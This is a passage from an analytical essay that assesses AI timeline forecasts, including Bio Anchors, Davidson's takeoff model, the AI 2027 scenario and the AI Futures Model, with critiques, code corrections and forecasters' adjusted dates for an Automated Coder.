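Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. The report did not account for training runs getting longer, but this was a small omission. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. In the rough calculation above, correcting that number alone moves the date from 2049 to 2035, and using the full 10.7-fold growth moves it to 2031.

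Cotra had warned that this part of the model was the least researched. The estimate came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no AI has yet performed. But progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than progress on the old image task. The adjustment made the error worse but didn't cause it, since the rough calculation would still have given a date in the early 2040s with a 16-month halving time.

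Cotra also misjudged which way the model was likely to be wrong in the short run. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Bio Anchors described itself as probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than 50 years away. Karnofsky suspected that it was too conservative overall, but mostly because someone might find a more efficient approach than brute-force training. Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky singled out the growth rate that turned out to matter most.

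### Correcting Davidson's model

Davidson, who developed the semi-informative priors discussed earlier, published a successor to Bio Anchors for Open Philanthropy in 2023. It keeps the computation requirement but adds a feedback loop in which AI attracts investment and speeds up research as it automates more tasks, bringing further automation closer. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute. With Davidson's settings, AI could automate the whole economy in about 2040.

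In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update*. Crox first raised the yearly growth of effective compute from Davidson's estimate of about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, as implied by measurements from Epoch AI.

The second change lowered the requirement for full automation from Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox estimated that the best AIs of late 2024 had used the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute, and going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 200,000 times more.

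| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox summarises the result as "around 2030" because it also allows for scenarios in which growth slows. In the most conservative scenario, full automation arrives in about 2035.

The faster growth deserves more trust than the 2.5% because it was measured, and by itself it brings the date forward by about five years. The 2.5% is Crox's judgement. It is hard to ground in data, according to the update, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The most aggressive scenario has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. Crox's 2030 date also can't count as a successful prediction by Davidson's model, since it relies on what AI could do in 2024. At most, it shows that the model's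 structure can produce short timelines with updated inputs.

### Which critics were right

Several people criticised Bio Anchors before its inputs could be checked, including the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that it amounted to an elaborate way of assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. That objection has mattered little so far, because Cotra's price forecast was about right. Nostalgebraist also argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Alexander considers this second argument more important, and the later data support it.

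Yudkowsky rejected the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. The choice of anchors turned out to matter less than the dispute over it suggests. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized AI with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Alexander sees only one notable break in trend since 2020, which came when AIs began to use more computation while answering. He thinks it is too small to count as the new approach Yudkowsky expected or to explain Cotra's error. Yudkowsky was still right that the 2050s were too late.

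Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the criticism that has held up best. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress and pointed out that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single values. The model therefore included great uncertainty about the computation required, which spans 13 powers of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors, but almost none about how soon developers would reach it. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic gains of anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, the rough calculation would have ranged from 2035 to 2049. Leaving out this parameter uncertainty, which Cotra could have represented, made the forecast look more certain than it was.

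### Older forecasts from brain size

Cotra's method has a long history. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg all estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted it for the late 2020s.

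Moravec's first date was clearly wrong. In 1988 it was 22 years away, and 38 years have now passed. An allowance for model error would have been useful. Eleven years after the first forecast, Moravec postponed the date by thirty years, much more than the time that had passed.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues nevertheless consider the method's record surprisingly good. They compare these forecasts with what other people probably expected at the time, and by that standard a date in the late 2020s does look perceptive. But Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not passed, so the main evidence in their favour is that many forecasters now agree with them. If those forecasters are too optimistic, so were Kurzweil and Legg. People are also more likely to remember an old forecast that matches current opinion, which may make the record look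 better than it is.

### How AI 2027 has fared so far

*AI 2027* is a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI progress in stages. In the scenario, a fictional company automates its coding in early 2027, and AI becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The predictions are dated, so the AI Futures Project can measure how closely events are following them.

The AI Futures Project first graded its AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the scenario, it estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast. It averaged the multipliers within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then combined the categories. The result was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

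The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI will be able to do with it.

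Results varied widely between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The METR time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing 1.04 times as fast as a trajectory from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory they had originally published, which contained an error.

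A forecast can also appear to be running late because it overestimated the starting point rather than the rate of change. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, was well behind the scenario's schedule, largely because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start. It wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

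By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The authors no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, or the late-2025 compute predictions, so the change of sample may explain some of the rise. They named public attention to AI as their biggest predictive error, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They also judged the scenario less accurate for mid-2026 than for the start of the year, in particular because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects into one national effort. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's assessment from autumn 2025, gave a more favorable estimate, with progress only about a month behind.

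Unlike Bio Anchors, *AI 2027* has so far predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. The error is modest for such an aggressive scenario. The authors expect an Automated Coder in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%. Todd adds that the scenario described the authors' single most likely path, which was earlier than their median. But it underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

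The authors' experience shows how hard it is to judge an allowance for model error before the outcome is known. Their original model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland used 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In December 2025 Lifland thought the later date looked better. By August 2026 the authors disagreed about when an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, would arrive. Lifland's median was January 2030 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. Neither milestone has arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether Lifland's adjustment improved the forecast.

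### Eighteen months of forecasts scored

Todd's comparison from October 2026 covers a wider group, including AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
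| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

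Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's but still much too low. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 researchers about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Company leaders have a commercial reason to make bold predictions, but over this period, heavily discounting their predictions would have led to larger errors than accepting them with a delay of up to a year.

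Some forecasts were about right or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd gives two reasons for the larger errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that, on steady trends like these, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

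Other evaluations found errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%, but they underestimated the revenue of AI companies by a factor of about two. Cotra took the survey in December 2024 and was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. These errors go against the usual assumption that AI does better in tests than in business.

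An outside assessment of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, is also mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as unresolved and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that AI models anyone can download would fall behind. The longest-running record comes from the annual State of AI Report, which has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Even a year ahead, a third of these specialists' predictions were wrong, though the totals don't show whether events came earlier or later than predicted.

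### What past errors imply about a long delay

Until transformative AI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. Moravec's forecast of 2010 has failed, while a forecast of 2100 can't be proved wrong yet. A list of failed arrival dates will therefore always make forecasters look too optimistic. Forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and growth rates don't have this problem, because they can miss in either direction. Since 2020, most of the large errors in these forecasts have been underestimates of the pace of progress.

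Those misses are not independent, however. Many of the forecasts in Todd's table extrapolated the slower trend from before 2024, so a single acceleration made them all wrong. Bio Anchors and Davidson's model both underestimated algorithmic progress. Counting each miss as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence that forecasters are biased towards late dates. Moving today's forecasts earlier to correct for that bias would also be risky, because many forecasters have already adjusted to the faster trend, as Todd had by the end of 2025.

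The size of the errors is more useful for judging the chance of a very long delay. Measured in powers of ten, effective compute grew about 2.6 times as fast as Cotra expected. If today's aggressive models overestimate growth by the same factor, a median three years away would become nearly eight years away, in late 2034. Progress would have to be more than six times slower than the model assumes to push the median beyond 2045. If effective compute is now growing 10.7-fold a year, that means growth of less than 50% a year, starting almost immediately. Nothing in the record since 2020 comes close to such a slowdown, so ordinary errors in growth rates explain delays of years much better than delays of decades.

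A long delay could also come from a lack of suitable training environments, which the growth rates don't measure. Most of the milestones AI has reached earlier than forecast are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Karnofsky's summary of Bio Anchors had already noted that training environments could remain an obstacle even if developers could afford all the computation.

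## Audits of the models themselves

Anyone can check a timeline model's equations and code before its predictions can be tested. Readers have done this most thoroughly for the model that the AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used it to estimate when a leading company would develop a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that the company could run, using 5% of its computing power, in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They released their code and offered to pay people who found mistakes. The corrections that followed moved one version's median by more than two years.

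### Two methods

The first method, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements. In early 2025 the best AI had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The authors estimated how quickly this horizon was doubling (every 4.5 months) and how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, then calculated when AI would reach it. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better AIs in-house than on sale, and moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

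Nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was 10 years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks.

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human on these tasks. They then divided the further progress needed to do the real job into seven gaps and estimated each in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also took part.

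| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The second method's median date was 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. All three used the same equations, so the five-year spread comes entirely from their judgements about the inputs.

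### How a curve reaches infinity

In the first method, Lifland gave 45% probability and Jurkovic 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

T(n) = t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

where t is the length of the first doubling and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the last, here 0.9. As n increases, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total gets ever closer to t/(1 − d) but never exceeds it. With these numbers the limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. This is before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

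As a result, the required horizon makes little difference in the superexponential case:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 10,000 years | 26 | 118 months | 42 months |

Replacing Jurkovic's requirement with Lifland's adds more than two years to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. Assuming faster doublings therefore removes most of the effect of the forecasters' very large disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

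The value of d, however, matters a great deal. If each doubling were 15% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 30 months. At 5% it would take seven and a half years, and at 1% more than 37 years. The April 2025 model used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland called this choice crude in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), and said that 0.9 had seemed roughly reasonable. The model's published range of dates therefore left out the uncertainty in d, one of its most influential numbers, much as Cotra's range had left out the uncertainty in the growth rates.

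In a May 2025 revision, Lifland gave d a range and made several other changes. The first method's median moved from 2027 to 2029, and its 90th percentile moved from 2039 to 2052. The second method's 90th percentile reached 2095. Because the same changes can move the long tail much further than the median, a tail taken directly from a model deserves much less trust than the median.

### titotal's critique

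In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both methods. One of its main objections was that the authors had little reason to choose this particular curve. They had offered four arguments for it:

- Companies were releasing AIs sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would make progress look faster than it was, so it was a reason to expect slower growth. The authors withdrew the argument.
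- For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples, because examples of short tasks are far more plentiful.
- The time horizon had recently been doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven. titotal pointed out that this could be a temporary burst, or a switch to a faster but steady rate.
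- An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. The authors had mentioned this without fully endorsing it.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached a horizon of only a few months by then.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that the original reasoning was underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. But the forecasters now think superexponential growth deserved a probability above 45%, and Lifland has since raised his to about 90%. They give two arguments. The first is the one about infinite horizons, which they now endorse. If AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length, the horizon has to reach infinity at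 some finite level of effective compute, and an exponential curve never does. The second is that planning, noticing mistakes and breaking a problem into parts matter more as tasks get longer, and these skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should need less progress than early ones.

The first argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when; it is also consistent with a horizon that grows steadily for another decade and then shoots up. To choose a shape, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what the answers implied for d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave 0.7. Since no single value fits both, the chosen formula probably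 bends too early and then not sharply enough.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland conceded that this dependence on intuition was unavoidable until forecasters could agree on a trend to extrapolate. The data on time horizons therefore can't rule out a long delay.

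### Running the model backwards

titotal's second line of attack was that the authors had not tested the model against the past. Running its equations backwards from 2025 implied that AI had made progress about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. For earlier years, the equations even implied that AI had been slowing researchers down.

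The cause was a coding error. The model started with AI multiplying the speed of research by about 1.1 and ended, in Lifland's median case, with a superhuman coder multiplying it by 8.5. To fill in the values between, the code took the geometric mean of the two multipliers at the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this only to the part of each multiplier above 1, which is the part that AI contributes:

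1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The model had AI tripling the speed of research halfway to the milestone, when Lifland intended it to less than double the speed. According to the AI Futures Project, fixing this line of code delayed the median by about nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better. The project admits the better fit was partly luck, since it hadn't compared the curve with past data before publishing. It also gives such tests limited weight, because METR's series has few points and combines three sets of tasks.

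### Differences between the write-up and the code

The write-up of the second method fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which implied that AI would match the best human during 2026. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first accused the authors of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them there and withdrew the accusation. The authors replied that the curve had informed their choices, and they reworded the text to make this clear. They later dropped RE-Bench from their modelling, agreeing that the step had little point.

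A widely shared graph had a similar problem. It showed time horizons rising along a curve on which each doubling was supposedly 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and no run of the model had produced the curve. The authors later found a mistake in the plotting code as well. They apologised, but argued that the graph had understated their case. The curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical run, so new AIs that landed on it were ahead of the model's prediction.

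In both cases, readers could easily have mistaken a judgement for a calculation. The authors have since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They still think a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and that people who refuse to estimate a date end up assuming one anyway, for example when they decide whether to spend years training for a career.

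### Does the starting point matter?

A separate dispute began when a Reddit user reran the first method with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with that horizon could do almost nothing, yet the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, a year or so away. The median moved only to 2035.

The reason is that the formula's 45-month limit doesn't depend on where the curve starts. Starting 60 billion times lower adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. If each doubling is shorter than the last, they add only eight months to the time needed to reach a 10-year horizon. Peter Johnson, another reader paid for finding faults, argued that the superexponential runs therefore determined the early half of the forecast almost regardless of AI's current abilities.

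Lifland at first replied that a median anywhere from 2027 to 2035 was a substantial response to the change, but later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably for very low starting points. The AI Futures Project's fuller answer is that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, a weaker AI must also have a longer doubling time. Extending the same curve back to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years, which puts the infinite horizon more than 160 years away.

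This answer is consistent, and it makes the starting point matter again, but it ties the doubling time of 4.5 months to the time horizon of 15 minutes. Anyone who updates the model with a newer time horizon has to re-estimate the doubling time too. A small error in that estimate has a large effect, because the formula divides the doubling time by 0.1.

The authors worked out the combined effect of titotal's and Johnson's corrections, plus a few small ones of their own. With Lifland's inputs, the first method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

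### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single three-stage model. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, ending with the arrival of an Automated Coder. In the second, it develops "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, possibly as far as superintelligence.

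The first stage still uses METR's time horizons, but relates them to effective compute instead of the calendar. The simulation starts in 2012 and uses past growth to estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts that into the effective compute required. As effective compute rises towards that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, which speeds up research through the same kind of feedback as in Kwa's model. If investment or hiring slows, the time horizon grows more slowly too. The 2025 method also allowed for this, but more crudely.

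Coding alone can't speed up research without limit, because someone still has to choose the experiments and the chips to run them on are limited. Lifland told AXRP that even unlimited coding labour might make research only about 15 times faster in the model. The later stages depend mainly on better research taste, which makes every experiment more valuable. Improvement in taste can accelerate by itself if each tenfold improvement in algorithms increases AI's research effort by more than accumulated research must increase to achieve the next one. Each round of improvement is then faster than the last.

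With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste were improving, according to the AI Futures Project. The doublings get faster in 38% of runs, but in others the process stalls until more computing power is available. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive early and transformative AI much later, although growth in computing power would keep driving progress in the meantime.

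### Why the forecast moved by five years

The new model put a superhuman coder about three to five years later than the old one. With median inputs, the old method gave January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the larger gap into four parts:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
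| Smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Revised inputs, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year later |

New measurements showed that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied, but this explains only about 0.6 of the five years. Changes to the model's structure explain at least three, and the largest change concerned diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast for as long as the productivity gain lasted. But each improvement uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the same productivity yields less and less progress. As Lifland told AXRP, even an AI that made research a million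 times faster would achieve little if algorithms were already close to their best possible efficiency.

This mistake went unnoticed in the first version, which is a reason to expect that other structural errors remain. But correcting a known error doesn't guarantee a more accurate date, because that error may have been offsetting another.

### Coding uplift and revenue

An August 2026 update added two alternatives to time horizons. The group prefers coding uplift, whose main advantage is that forecasters disagree much less about how much uplift an Automated Coder implies than about what time horizon it needs.

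The authors include a simple version that anyone can calculate by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the arrival of an Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings, and at five months each they take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

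| Input changed | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

None of these changes moves the date by more than two years. Uplift minus 1 would have to take about four and a half years to double, roughly eleven times as long as Kokotajlo estimates, to put the Automated Coder beyond 2045. Ordinary measurement errors can't produce such a delay, though a trend that stopped growing could.

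The inputs are still hard to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between two sources. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because the developers who valued AI most were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, up from 1.25 in surveys seven months earlier. That rise implies a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who had the impression that growth had been slower.

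An outside estimate suggests that 2 may be too low. METR (2026) calculated how much more productive an eightfold increase in code would make Anthropic's researchers if they spent half their time coding and AI didn't help with the rest. A standard economic model of production gives a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. That is the gain for research as a whole, so the gain in coding alone would be larger. But the amount of code overstates useful work, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Better data may not be coming, because developers are now so reluctant to work without AI that METR struggles to find a comparison group.

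The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses the leading company's revenue when an Automated Coder arrives, and the model converts this into a capability level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies devote to customers, so the authors assume slower growth than in recent years.

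### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

Kokotajlo found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident as a result. Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs before seeing what dates they produced, which makes the agreement more impressive than if the inputs had come afterwards. (Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing some inputs.)

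But the methods have a lot in common. Each one sets a single number for the effective compute, or equivalent capability, that an Automated Coder needs. The same model then turns that number into a date, using the same projections of chips, staff and algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. The three trends also track the same few AIs over the same years, so an unusually good period for AI coding would raise all of them.

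Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, although both used the same three methods. When one person's methods produce results that are closer together than two people's forecasts, much of that agreement probably comes from the person's general sense of how fast AI is moving.

Suppose each of the three methods has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, and 20 of those 30 percentage points come from something all three share, such as the projection of effective compute. The chance that all three are wrong is then just over 20%, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. Agreement among the methods is a good reason to worry less about problems specific to one of them, such as the shape of the time-horizon curve, but almost no reason to worry less about problems they share.

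Thomas Kwa's simpler model at METR is a somewhat more independent check. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the December model, and doesn't use time horizons. Kwa also assumed that AI never automates research completely and that its abilities never grow superexponentially. The model still reaches 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, and the date falls after 2036 only if automation is unusually slow and diminishing returns are unusually steep. So an early date doesn't depend on the curve that titotal criticised. However, Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses that came partly from other timeline models, and the projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's.

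All these models also assume that more research effort reliably produces algorithmic progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's reply, who works on AI safety, objected that AI may still need at least one more breakthrough, and put the chance of this above 50%. Such a breakthrough could take one year or thirty, and fixing bugs in a model would not account for that wait if its equations don't include it.

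## Expert judgement and surveys

A breakthrough that nobody has thought of yet can't be an input to a model, so forecasters who suspect that AI needs one have to allow for it by judgement. A few have published their model's output next to their adjusted figures. The difference shows how much they distrusted the model and whether they expected its dates to be too early or too late.

### Cotra's 10% reserve

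In her 2020 report, Cotra gave 90% of her probability to the six anchors and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that, with 2020 algorithms, transformative AI would take more computation than any developer could afford. In effect, she used the mixture formula with 90% trust in her estimates and a fallback in which transformative AI never arrives.

The reserve moves the median only from about 2049 to 2052, but it makes up much of the long tail. The report gave a 78% chance of arrival by 2100, and the reserve accounts for 10 of the remaining 22 percentage points. Without it, the chance by 2100 would have been 87%. The reserve also caps the cumulative probability of arrival at 90%.

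Cotra's 10% allowed for only one kind of mistake. She set aside no comparable probability for effective compute growing much faster than she assumed, which is what happened.

### Three people adjust the same model

In December 2025, Lifland's inputs to the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. His all-things-considered forecast moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085. This stretched the late end of the distribution more than the middle, lengthening the wait to the median by about a third and the wait to the 90th percentile by nearly two thirds.

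His two main reasons were that the model might contain unknown mistakes and that a shortage of training data might hold AI back more than it does in the model. He allowed less for mistakes than he had with the previous model because the group had tested the new one more thoroughly. Such adjustments rest partly on intuition, which the AI Futures Project expects to improve as a forecaster learns more facts and weighs more arguments.

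By August 2026 three of the group's forecasters had published adjusted dates for an Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' medians are within 26 months of each other, but their 90th percentiles span 40 years. Smooth curves fitted to their dates imply that the chance of waiting beyond 2045 is roughly 19% for Lifland, 12% for Halstead and well under 1% for Kokotajlo. All three used the same model and the same three methods of setting its requirements, so they disagree about a long delay because they used different inputs and trust the result to different degrees.

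Halstead cut the model's figures by feel, from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035, but we can use the mixture formula to work out how much trust in the model those cuts imply. With the 3% yearly fallback from the worked example, the first cut implies about 83% trust and the second about 85%. But an Automated Coder is an easier milestone than transformative AI, so a higher fallback would be reasonable. At 10% a year, the implied trust is between 68% and 75%.

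Some of Halstead's doubts pointed towards a shorter timeline. He expected investment in computing to be higher than in the model's inputs, and early results from an unpublished evaluation suggested that AI was close to human experts at choosing experiments. But he also thought that AI's unreliable judgement and alignment problems might come to limit its usefulness for coding, and that unknown factors should move the median later.

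Halstead then separately adjusted the time between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, so he gave each simulated run a maximum length for this stage, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, in case research involves steps that can't be hurried. As a result, at least three quarters of his runs complete this stage within ten years, and most of his long tail comes from the wait for the Automated Coder.

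Kokotajlo, by contrast, made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's, because its three methods gave similar results to each other and to a fourth, which extended the *AI 2027* scenario at the pace of actual events. He moved his median one month earlier and said he knew of no other argument strong enough to change his forecast much.

His range leaves little room for the model to be wrong. Suppose the model gave no probability to dates after April 2030, so that his remaining 10% came entirely from distrust of the model. With a 3% fallback, that would allow for only about 11% distrust, and any late dates in the model itself would reduce the allowance further. So little distrust is hard to justify when the methods that agreed all share one projection of effective compute.

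All three forecasts assume that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group explicitly adopted only in August. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Lifland's December and August figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

### The November 2026 update

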